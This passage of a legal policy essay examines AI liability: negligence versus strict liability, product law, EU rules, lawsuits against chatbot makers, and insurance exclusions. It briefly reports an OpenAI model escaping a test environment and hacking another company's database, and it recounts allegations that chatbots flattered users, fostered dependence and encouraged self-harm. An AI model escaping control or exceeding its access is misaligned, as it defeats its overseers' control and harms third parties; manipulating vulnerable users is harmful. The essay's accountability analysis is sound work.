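### Finding a standard without a settled custom

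Industry custom would help the patient if every other vendor held back unusual doses, and it would help the vendor if none did. *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) limits the vendor's ability to rely on custom. Two tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Their owner argued that most tugs carried no radio, but Learned Hand, the judge behind the Hand test, held that a whole industry can lag behind what reasonable care requires.

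*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) concludes from this history that even voluntary AI standards can have legal force. Its main example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The law doesn't generally require companies to follow the framework, but a court could use it to judge what was reasonable.

Choi doubts that the framework would do much to settle what reasonable care requires. It lists broad aims such as safety and fairness, leaves the choice of measurements and thresholds to "human judgment," and acknowledges that experts disagree on how to measure risks reliably. A jury could not use it to determine how many test prescriptions a dosing assistant needs or what error rate is too high. A vendor could plausibly claim to follow it and still decline to run the $30,000 check.

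Because practices vary so much, Choi suggests judging AI developers as courts judge doctors, by whether they followed a recognized custom in their field. This would protect a company that chose a respectable minority approach, but not one whose practices no expert would defend. The drawback is that if no vendor had adopted the dose check, leaving it out would be customary, and the patient could no longer rely on *The T.J. Hooper*. Under the ordinary standard, a developer has to know the techniques in common use and may have to do better than its industry, though it need not adopt research that is not yet well established.

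A company's published safety policy can also be used as evidence against it. If the vendor had promised to test every high-risk drug but skipped tacrolimus, the patient would show the jury that promise. Courts generally admit a company's own rules as evidence but do not treat them as the legal standard, because companies could otherwise protect themselves by promising little.

State laws now require some of these policies. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. Each state's attorney general enforces the California and New York laws. Injured people cannot sue for a violation of either law, but they may be able to use the violation as evidence in a negligence case. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain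 that courts treat a breach of a safety statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

That condition excludes the pharmacy case. SB 53 concerns disasters that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property, such as an attack with a weapon that AI helped to build. The victims of such an attack could use the developer's published plan against it, but the plan would be of almost no help to the transplant patient. Complying with the law would not necessarily protect a developer either, because courts usually treat legal requirements as a minimum.

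### Product or service

The patient might avoid some of these difficulties by claiming that the assistant was a defective product. In California, a patient who shows that a product's design was a substantial factor in the injury can shift the burden to the manufacturer to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The vendor would have to justify selling the assistant without the dose check.

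Whether product liability law applies to software is unsettled. Van der Merwe and colleagues wrote in 2024 that courts usually did not apply it to software unless the software was part of a physical object. Since then, a Missouri appeals court has treated a ride-hailing app as a product, and a federal trial court has done the same for a chatbot. A California court declined to treat social media platforms as products but let negligence claims against them continue. Choi sees a reason to call AI a service, since teams of people keep managing it after its release.

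The classification changes less than the term "strict liability" suggests. Many courts decide whether a design is defective by comparing its risks and benefits, much as they would in a negligence case. Some instead ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. That test would work well for a tenfold dosing error, but it can leave people who never bought the product without a claim. After a bomber used fertilizer as an explosive, a federal appeals court rejected a claim against the manufacturer because the fertilizer was as safe as a farmer would expect.

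Ramakrishnan's main objection is that product liability covers only products a company has sold or distributed commercially. It would not cover a stolen model or one that a developer uses only internally. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked into another company's database. Nobody had sold that model, so a victim would need a negligence claim. Product law also focuses jurors on the design of the finished product, even though the failure may have been too little testing or an employee who ignored a warning.

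### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from claims that treat them as the publisher of other people's content. Choi and others doubt that it covers AI output, such as the dosing assistant's advice, because the company's own system generates the words.

A vendor could also argue that the First Amendment protects its assistant's answers as speech. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable to two people who ate poisonous mushrooms after consulting its encyclopedia. But the court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because a pilot uses a chart as a technical tool. A dose suggested to a pharmacist resembles the chart more than the book. The free speech defense may be stronger for a chatbot that discusses politics or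 grief, since its answers are closer to the book.

### Ramakrishnan's defense of negligence

Most legal scholars who write about AI liability have favored a stricter standard than negligence. Ramakrishnan defends negligence mainly because AI creates benefits that its developers cannot charge for. Suppose a developer must decide how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer has to pay damages whenever someone uses an answer for self-harm, it may make the model refuse too often, which would hurt people with ordinary questions. Having to pay only when its policy was unreasonable gives the developer a reason to balance the risk of self-harm against the benefit of answering those questions.

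He also argues that negligence works better when a disaster would bankrupt the developer, for the reason Shavell gave. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion of harm. A basic safety program costs $10 million and lowers the chance of that harm from 2% to 1%. An advanced program costs $50 million and lowers it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and lowers it to 0.1%.

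Under strict liability, the developer would choose the basic program, which has an expected cost of $60 million, including the 1% chance of losing all its assets, compared with $75 million for the advanced program. Under negligence, it would choose the advanced program if a court would accept that as reasonable, because its expected cost would then be only $50 million. If a court would accept only the comprehensive program, the developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid liability, and would do better to keep the basic program and risk bankruptcy. In that case, Ramakrishnan's figures do not support his view that the developer would also have a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive program. Although the comprehensive program is by far the best for society, a court that required it would get less safety than one that accepted the advanced program.

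Ramakrishnan wants courts to change negligence law in two ways. The first is a malfunction doctrine, which would let a jury infer carelessness from a model's clearly flawed behavior alone, such as encouraging a user's suicide. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove it had been careful. Courts could recognize a malfunction by asking whether the behavior would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, or whether it violated a clear expectation of safety. Misreading a legible prescription by a factor of ten would probably qualify, while a plausible but mistaken diagnosis would not.

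This would help patients who cannot find an expert witness. Many people who understand the most advanced models have worked for the companies that make them, may still own shares in those companies, or need the companies' permission to study the models.

The second change would widen the duty of care, so that a developer must take reasonable care not to release a system that commits fraud or similar wrongs. The defrauded customer and the distressed child would then have a claim. Ramakrishnan does not want a general duty to avoid emotional harm, because users who grieved when OpenAI withdrew an older model could then sue as well. He cites as precedent a 2023 decision in which New York's highest court let fraud victims sue an investment bank for failing to supervise an employee whose past behavior should have warned it.

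### Why liability can discourage testing

The patient's case depends heavily on the vendor's own test results. If the vendor had never tested for decimal errors, there would be no rejected proposal for a jury to read. Van der Merwe and colleagues warned of this incentive to avoid investigating risks.

Ramakrishnan considers this especially harmful in AI because governments and researchers depend on developers to discover what their models can do. Regulators can require drug and car makers to run tests, but American AI developers face few such requirements. Liability can even favor letting anyone download a model, which is riskier than offering it only through the developer's own servers. The developer's logs may record a hacker's use of a model on those servers, but if the hacker downloaded the model, victims may never be able to prove which one was used.

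Strict liability would not solve the problem, because proof that a developer knew of a danger would still raise punitive damages, and any evidence that its model had caused harm would become more costly to it. The malfunction doctrine might help more, since a vendor could no longer defeat a claim by having no records. But it would not give the vendor a reason to report a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

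Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could go further by allowing extra damages against developers that fail to look for harms or disclose them, and by making directors personally liable if they did not hire independent investigators before a catastrophe. He still doubts that this would be enough. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI. Two years later, with dangerous capabilities emerging, he considers regulation before any harm occurs urgently necessary.

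### Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, another law professor, shares Shavell's concern that negligence leaves a company's choice of activity mostly unexamined. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), he expects courts to ask whether a developer used well-established safety techniques, but not whether anyone should have built such a system when so little was known about controlling it. Under strict liability, the developer would have to consider that second question itself.

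Weil also argues that strict liability works even when experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. A regulator has to settle the disagreement before it can write a rule, whereas a developer under strict liability pays for whatever harm happens. But an overconfident developer will still take too few precautions.

The law already applies strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) offers legislators a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes. Courts rarely add to the list, according to van der Merwe and colleagues, so legislatures would probably have to make this change. Weil also proposes making punitive damages easier to obtain, as summarized in *Tort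 Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*.

A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design, SB 358, is narrower. It would make an AI developer liable if an agent's conduct would be a legal wrong for a human, and neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could have foreseen it. For example, if a user told an agent to start a profitable business and it secretly stole strangers' identities, the user would have done nothing wrong, but the developer could be liable even if the victims could not name a precaution that would have prevented the theft.

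Ramakrishnan replies that courts can already treat the release itself as careless. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in 2014 that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by claiming its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent, and he expects that such a defense would anger a jury.

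The drug precedent probably helps less than he suggests. It concerns a product that nobody should use, whereas an AI model that occasionally does terrible things may be useful to millions of people. A jury could easily decide that releasing the model was reasonable, which would leave its victims to bear the remaining harm. Weil wants to close this gap, but doing so could lead developers to withdraw useful services, and neither author estimates how many.

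Others would choose the liability rule according to the type of harm. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, would apply negligence to some uses of AI and product liability, strict liability or new legislation to others. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) also opposes a blanket rule of strict liability for AI harms. Choi adds that strict liability encourages better precautions only if developers know how to prevent the harm at a sensible cost. If they do not, it only penalizes releasing AI, which might still appeal to people who think AI is not ready for release.

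### Ball's objections and the contract alternative

Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, doubts that tort law should govern AI at all. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he argues that lawyers have never managed to define a standard of care for software, and that American judges tend to expand liability over time without a legislative vote. He also objects that a few lucky claimants win large sums while others get little. He thinks liability only weakly encourages companies to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to ignore such extreme losses.

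Ball would let companies divide most risks by contract. Their AI systems could negotiate terms for each customer, so that a florist might get generous protection and a hospital much less. In return, AI companies would be shielded from tort claims. He also considers a compromise in which a company that follows recognized safety practices could not be sued.

Ball's contract proposal suits the pharmacy better than the patient, because the pharmacy can refuse bad terms or choose another AI assistant, while the patient has no part in the negotiation. Ball suggests that contracts could include compensation for outsiders and that legislators could set minimum terms. Those terms would have to provide the protection that outsiders now get from tort law, and someone would still have to decide how much protection to require.

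Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, argues in *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that judges and state officials lack the technical expertise to make the rules, and that small developers cannot afford to follow dozens of different state laws. Weil answers that the basic rules of negligence are much the same in every state, and that strict liability does not give companies a list of requirements to follow.

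Frazier wants Congress to prevent such a patchwork. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on many state AI regulations in 2025, but the Senate removed it by 99 to 1. Two other federal proposals would address liability directly. The AI LEAD Act would let injured people sue AI developers under a federal version of product liability. The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would override some state laws and require developers to prevent foreseeable harm to users, with the Federal Trade Commission enforcing that duty. A patient injured by a pharmacy's assistant might gain more from the right to sue under the AI LEAD Act than from a duty that only an agency can enforce.

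### Europe's choice

The European Union's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 expressly treats software as a product, including AI and programs that customers use over the internet. It exempts free, open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products remain under the previous rules.

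If the tacrolimus patient were in Europe, they would have to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but not carelessness. The directive makes each of these easier to prove. A court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence. It must presume a defect if the vendor refuses, or if an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the harm. The malfunction rule resembles Ramakrishnan's proposal for American negligence law. The vendor can try to rebut either presumption, or argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though its own test results would defeat that argument. The vendor cannot limit its liability to the patient by contract.

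The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial losses or discrimination. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped with some of those excluded claims by letting courts presume, in certain cases, that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. The EU abandoned it in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note. Someone unfairly denied a loan by an AI system therefore still depends on national fault rules and anti-discrimination laws, which vary by member state.

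## The court record: AI lawsuits and what companies changed after them

The tacrolimus patient's lawyer would find few decided cases to rely on. Most lawsuits over injuries from AI are at an early stage, and most of the injured people were using a chatbot themselves, with no pharmacist or doctor in between. No court has tested the allegations in these cases. When a defendant asks for dismissal, the judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether the law would then allow a claim, so a plaintiff who gets past this stage has not yet proved anything.

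### Decisions on the evidence

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the deployer of a chatbot liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards, which the airline did not allow. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. A company can ignore an award of that size unless it expects thousands of similar claims.

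In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), the radio host Mark Walters sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial, partly because Walters had not shown negligence. He had not identified a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken and OpenAI had not. The judge reasoned that holding the company liable merely for releasing a model that sometimes makes mistakes would be strict liability. The judge examined OpenAI's precautions but not its decision to release ChatGPT, which is the limit of negligence that Weil describes.

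The largest verdict concerns a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. A driver using Tesla's Autopilot bent down to look for his phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, killing Naibel Benavides, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury found Tesla liable under product liability law for Autopilot's design and for inadequate warnings. It assigned a third of the blame to Tesla and the rest to the driver. According to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

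The pharmacy's AI vendor would probably defend itself as Tesla did, by blaming a careless human. That argument cut the compensation Tesla owed by two-thirds but did not reduce the punitive damages, which made up most of what it was ordered to pay. Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million (Fortune, 2025). Judge Beth Bloom declined to overturn the verdict because the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla's appeal is pending, so the company may still pay much less.

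*K.G.M. v. Meta* was about social media, but it may be the closest guide to how a jury would treat a chatbot. A young woman claimed that features such as autoplay and endless scrolling had addicted her as a child and damaged her mental health. Snap and TikTok settled before the trial for undisclosed sums, according to Associated Press' *TikTok Settles as Social Media Giants Face Landmark Trial* (2026). In March 2026, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta owed $4.2 million of the total and YouTube owed $1.8 million.

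The jury never considered product liability, because the judge had ruled that the platforms were services. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, which criticizes that ruling, explains that the judge considered negligence more adaptable to a new technology. The plaintiff won anyway, which supports Ramakrishnan's view that negligence can reach software companies without product liability law. The $4.2 million award is tiny for Meta, whose 2025 revenue of about $200 billion equals that amount every eleven minutes. Meta has more reason to worry about the thousands of similar suits pending in California.

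### Garcia v. Character Technologies

No suit over a chatbot user's death appears to have reached a verdict by early December 2026. In October 2024, Megan Garcia filed the suit that came closest, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. He had formed an intense attachment to a character on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional people. Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google. The founders had worked on the technology at Google, which later rehired them.

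Character.AI asked the court to dismiss Garcia's lawsuit, arguing that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words, that product liability does not apply to a service, and that it had no legal duty to prevent the harm. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) reproduces these arguments. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims continue. She found that the company owed a duty because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the company could control. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about ideas the chatbot expressed. Conway also said she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage, so the company could raise the First Amendment defense again later.

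In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Eric Goldman calls the ruling extremely dangerous for the AI industry. He argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does, so its design can't be separated from ideas. The distinction would be easier to draw for a dosing assistant, because a missing dose check is plainly a matter of design and a prescription error expresses no idea that anyone would want to protect.

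Conway's decision about Google could matter more to AI developers, because she allowed a claim against Google as the maker of a component, despite the protection component makers usually have. Goldman fears that any company supplying a model to another business could now be strictly liable for what that business builds. This is probably too broad a reading of the ruling, because Garcia alleged that Google took a substantial part in integrating its model into the app. A developer that helps a pharmacy vendor adapt its model to prescriptions would face a greater risk of liability than one that only sells access.

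No appeals court will review these points in Garcia's case, because the defendants agreed "in principle" to settle in January 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). They also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas, on terms they did not immediately disclose (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). Conway's ruling therefore remains one trial judge's view, which other judges can follow or ignore. Other developers cannot learn from it how much they would have to pay for a death like Sewell's.

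### The ChatGPT cases

The two legal organizations that represented Garcia later filed most of the early suits against OpenAI. Matthew and Maria Raine had sued first, in August 2025, over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. In February 2026, a California judge joined the Raines' case with 11 others as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP 5431). San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) records that OpenAI supported joining the cases and the Raines opposed it. The order also paused all 12 cases, including the Raines', which was already under way, until a new judge took over.

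Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen suits by late July, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more. By December 1, Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). None had reached a jury, and the litigation could last for years.

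The families allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to flatter users and make them dependent on it, without enough testing or warnings. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is a service, which would defeat the product liability claims. California trial judges have disagreed about this. The judge in *K.G.M.* considered social media a service, while the judge in *Neville v. Snap*, a case about teenagers who bought fentanyl through Snapchat, called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy." But *K.G.M.* shows that OpenAI could win this argument and still lose on negligence.

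A related federal case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. His estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his delusion that his family was spying on him and trying to kill him. His mother's estate is suing separately in the California proceeding. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss the federal case or pause it until the California proceeding ended. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that he refused in April 2026, partly because OpenAI may have known different things about the risk of suicide and the risk of violence toward others. The ruling allowed the federal case to continue but did not decide whether ChatGPT contributed to either death.

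### Shootings and medical advice

OpenAI has a stronger defense when a user commits a crime against someone else. A woman suing over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known his intentions and had no legal duty to give any warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

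OpenAI will find it harder to plead ignorance in the suits over the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, because it had banned the shooter's account the year before. It had not told the police. Monitoring can prevent harm, but it can also create evidence of what the company knew, a conflict van der Merwe and colleagues identified in safety testing. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports that OpenAI faced another such suit in November 2026, over a "personalized plan" that ChatGPT allegedly gave a North Carolina woman for murdering her husband.

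Two other suits resemble the pharmacy example. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT effectively practiced medicine without a license by designing a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. If they can prove this, OpenAI will not be able to shift the blame to a pharmacist, although it could still argue that its users should have consulted one.

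### Suits by states and a suit to stop development

On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own states' courts, as Florida had done in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the suits mainly accuse the company of claiming that ChatGPT was safe when it was harmful, especially to children. The states also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Many of these claims resemble those Meta settled with states in August 2026.

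A state suing over misleading claims usually does not have to prove that a product caused a particular person's injury, which is the hardest part of the families' cases. It can ask for penalties and a court order to change the product. It can also pursue harms too small or scattered for individual lawsuits. But a company can respond to a suit about false promises by promising less. Iowa has added a claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents, which is closer to the risks that worry AI safety researchers.

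On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced AI models. The defendants are OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

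Lawyers were already skeptical of such a suit in September, according to Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*. California's law generally requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property, and the catastrophe these plaintiffs want to prevent has not yet caused any such loss. Even if the nonprofits can show some other loss, a judge would have to decide how dangerous future models are without evidence from an accident.

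### What Character.AI and OpenAI changed

Character.AI and OpenAI have both added protections since families began suing them, as the following sequence shows. Each change also followed other pressure.

| Date | Change | Events around the same time |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI announces stricter filters for minors and a notice directing users to a suicide hotline | Garcia sues, and newspapers report Sewell's death |
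| December 2024 | Character.AI introduces a separate model for teenagers and promises parental controls | Two Texas families sue, and the Texas attorney general opens an investigation |
| April 2025 | OpenAI withdraws an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users too much | Users and journalists complain |
| September 2025 | OpenAI releases parental controls | The Raines sue in August; the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) begins an inquiry, and the Senate holds a hearing |
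| October 2025 | OpenAI updates how ChatGPT responds to users in crisis | The FTC inquiry and the Raines' suit continue |
| November 2025 | Character.AI stops users under 18 from having open-ended chats | More families sue, California passes a law on companion chatbots, and senators propose banning such chatbots for minors |
| January 2026 | OpenAI begins estimating users' ages to identify minors | OpenAI had announced the plan on the day of the September Senate hearing |
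| February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT | The court joins 12 suits, most of them involving that model |

ChatGPT's parental controls are the best evidence that a lawsuit changed what a company did. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published an account of its safety plans. It said it had meant to wait until after its next major update, but recent cases of people using ChatGPT in a crisis had led it to share more right away. A week later it promised parental controls within a month, and it kept that promise. The suit probably made OpenAI act sooner, but OpenAI might have added the controls eventually anyway, since other consumer technology companies already offered them.

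Character.AI made its October 2024 changes too soon after Garcia's suit to have designed them in response. The company may have been responding to Sewell's death eight months earlier, or it may have expected a lawsuit. Preparing for an expected suit would still be deterrence, but an outsider cannot distinguish that from ordinary concern about a child's death.

The ban on open-ended chats for minors was a much larger concession, and litigation probably contributed to it. By then Character.AI had spent a year defending itself in court and had failed to get Garcia's case dismissed. But in a statement Duffy quotes, the company acknowledged only "questions that have been raised" about teenagers' use of the technology, and regulators were raising those questions too. Its chief executive said minors made up less than 10% of its users, so the ban was also a smaller sacrifice than it might seem.

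Litigation is a weaker explanation for the retirement of GPT-4o. OpenAI had removed the model from ChatGPT in early August 2025, before the Raines sued, and restored it for paying customers within days because users protested. When OpenAI finally retired the model, it said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The lawsuits may have made OpenAI less willing to give in to a second protest, but the company had already wanted to replace the model.

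OpenAI withdrew the flattering update within days, without any suit over a death, which also shows that complaints alone can produce a quick change when the fix is easy. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, but before the families sued, the company promised the Canadian government that it would refer dangerous users to the police more often. Meta restricted its chatbots' conversations with teenagers in August 2025, weeks after Reuters revealed internal rules that had allowed the chatbots to flirt with children. Meta was already fighting thousands of suits about social media, though, so lawyers may also have influenced that decision.

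Tesla's conduct after *Benavides* is another reason to be cautious about crediting verdicts with changes at companies. Tesla stopped using the name Autopilot in its California marketing in early 2026, six months after the jury's decision. By then the state's motor vehicle regulator had threatened to suspend Tesla's license to sell cars unless it corrected the misleading name. The threat to stop its California sales was probably more urgent to Tesla than a damages award it could appeal.

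Lawsuits can also cause some of the other pressure on companies. The Raines' complaint made public long passages of their son's conversations with ChatGPT, which journalists quoted. His father and Garcia both testified at the Senate hearing the following month. A suit can therefore lead a company to change its product by revealing what happened, even if no court awards damages. This deterrence depends on bad publicity, so it would remain even if an insurer paid the settlement.

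### Whether the changes prevented harm

A new safety feature is only an intermediate step toward reducing harm, and evidence about its effects is scarce. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its crisis update had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80% across several kinds of mental health conversation. The company chose the test and defined "unsatisfactory" itself, and it did not measure whether fewer people were hurt.

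Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, after OpenAI had made all the changes in the table. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes his father's suit, one of the 33 in San Francisco. His family alleges that ChatGPT romanticized death and helped him schedule social media posts to appear after he died. His father told reporters that the family had no worries about ChatGPT, so parental controls would have done little for them. If the allegations are accurate, the changes to crisis responses also failed in his case, though we cannot tell from one death how many others they prevented.

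Ideally, a researcher would compare similar companies that did and did not face lawsuits, or the same company in places with different liability rules. Neither comparison is available, because the large chatbot developers have all been watching the same cases and OpenAI offers much the same ChatGPT in every American state. The most important effects of liability may also be missing from court records, such as when a developer delays a risky feature because its lawyers object.

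The cases that reach court are also unusual. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people a week, compared with 33 suits in the California proceeding. ChatGPT did not necessarily harm these people, and it may have helped some of them, but nobody can use the number of lawsuits to estimate how many it harmed.

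A suit is most likely when someone has died and left a written record of the conversation with an AI. Patients who never learn that software suggested the wrong dose do not sue, and neither do people whose losses the law won't compensate. Some families may decide that suing would be too painful. OpenAI's lawyers asked the Raines for a list of everyone who attended their son's memorial. In the social media cases, companies and teenagers have argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*.

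### Reducing exposure without reducing harm

A company can also lower its expected legal costs without making anyone safer, often most cheaply through its contract with users. In its answer to the Raines' suit, OpenAI said that Adam had broken its terms of use, which forbid minors to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent and forbid anyone to use it for self-harm. It also relied on a clause limiting its liability. Those terms can help OpenAI in court, but a suicidal teenager is unlikely to read them.

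Character.AI tried to send one Texas family's claims to private arbitration. The mother told the Senate hearing that the company's terms limited its liability to $100, although Character.AI denied having asserted that limit in her case. Companies do not always succeed in forcing arbitration. In an unrelated antitrust case, a federal judge refused to let Microsoft force ChatGPT users' claims into arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

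A defendant can gain more from secrecy than from a low settlement. Garcia (2025) told the senators that Character.AI had treated her son's final messages as confidential trade secrets. Because she settled before trial, the public will probably never see most of the evidence. Other developers then cannot learn from it which design decisions contributed to the death, and other families cannot use it in their own cases.

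A company can suffer from disclosure even if it wins the case. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, notes that defendants may have to hand over internal tests and risk assessments well before trial. This gives them a reason to fix problems that the documents would reveal, but also to write fewer documents.

Companies also try to change the law. In *Benavides*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups have asked the appeals court to vacate the verdict. They object to any duty to install safety features that are not yet standard in the industry, according to the Chamber's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). If the court agrees, Tesla's competitors would gain some protection from lawsuits as long as none of them adopted a better safeguard.

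In April 2026, OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have protected frontier developers from liability for catastrophes such as mass deaths or $1 billion in property damage, provided that they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. A developer that had published its reports and was merely negligent would have owed its victims nothing. Publishing a report would have given the developer better protection than insurance against such a catastrophe, at far lower cost.

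## The insurance record: what policies cover, exclude and cost

The pharmacy's AI vendor may already have silent cover for the overdose under its general liability policy, because until recently none of the standard exclusions concerned AI. The law firm Fenwick says cyber and technology errors and omissions policies could also cover AI losses without naming them. Jones Day (2026), another firm, adds that a company accused of exaggerating what its AI can do might claim on its directors' and officers' policy, and one whose logistics system broke down might claim for lost business on its property policy.

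This silent cover does little for safety. The insurer did not consider AI or ask about it, so the vendor pays the same premium with or without a dose check. The vendor also cannot be sure that a claim will be paid, because the insurer may argue that it never agreed to take on such a risk. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers were still silent on AI in September 2026.

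### The standard exclusions

American insurers rely heavily on policy wording drafted by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that in July 2025 ISO published six optional endorsements that exclude generative AI. An endorsement is a page that an insurer attaches to a policy to change its terms. Carrier Management (2026) describes the three that have attracted the most interest.

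CG 40 47, the broadest exclusion, removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury," a category that includes defamation and some invasions of privacy. CG 40 48 removes coverage only for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 removes coverage for bodily injury and property damage from a separate policy that covers a company's products and finished work.

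CG 40 48, in Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), withdraws cover for injury "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as a machine-based learning system that is trained on data and can create "content or responses." CG 35 08 uses the same definition. The pharmacy's dosing assistant would clearly meet it. An insurer might argue that a fraud detector does too, because it gives "responses," though few engineers would call it generative.

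The phrase "arising out of" is also broad, because many American courts read it as requiring only a loose causal connection. Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors, gives the example of a builder who uses AI only for a single cost estimate on a job. If the estimate contributes to a later claim, Rosanes reports, the exclusion could apply to that claim.

Suppose the pharmacy's website chatbot falsely tells a customer that a local doctor lost her license for selling opioids, and the doctor sues the pharmacy for defamation. The pharmacy's general liability policy would probably pay for its defense and any damages, but it would pay nothing if CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 were attached. CG 35 08 would make no difference, because it concerns only physical injury and damage.

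### Berkley's "absolute" exclusion

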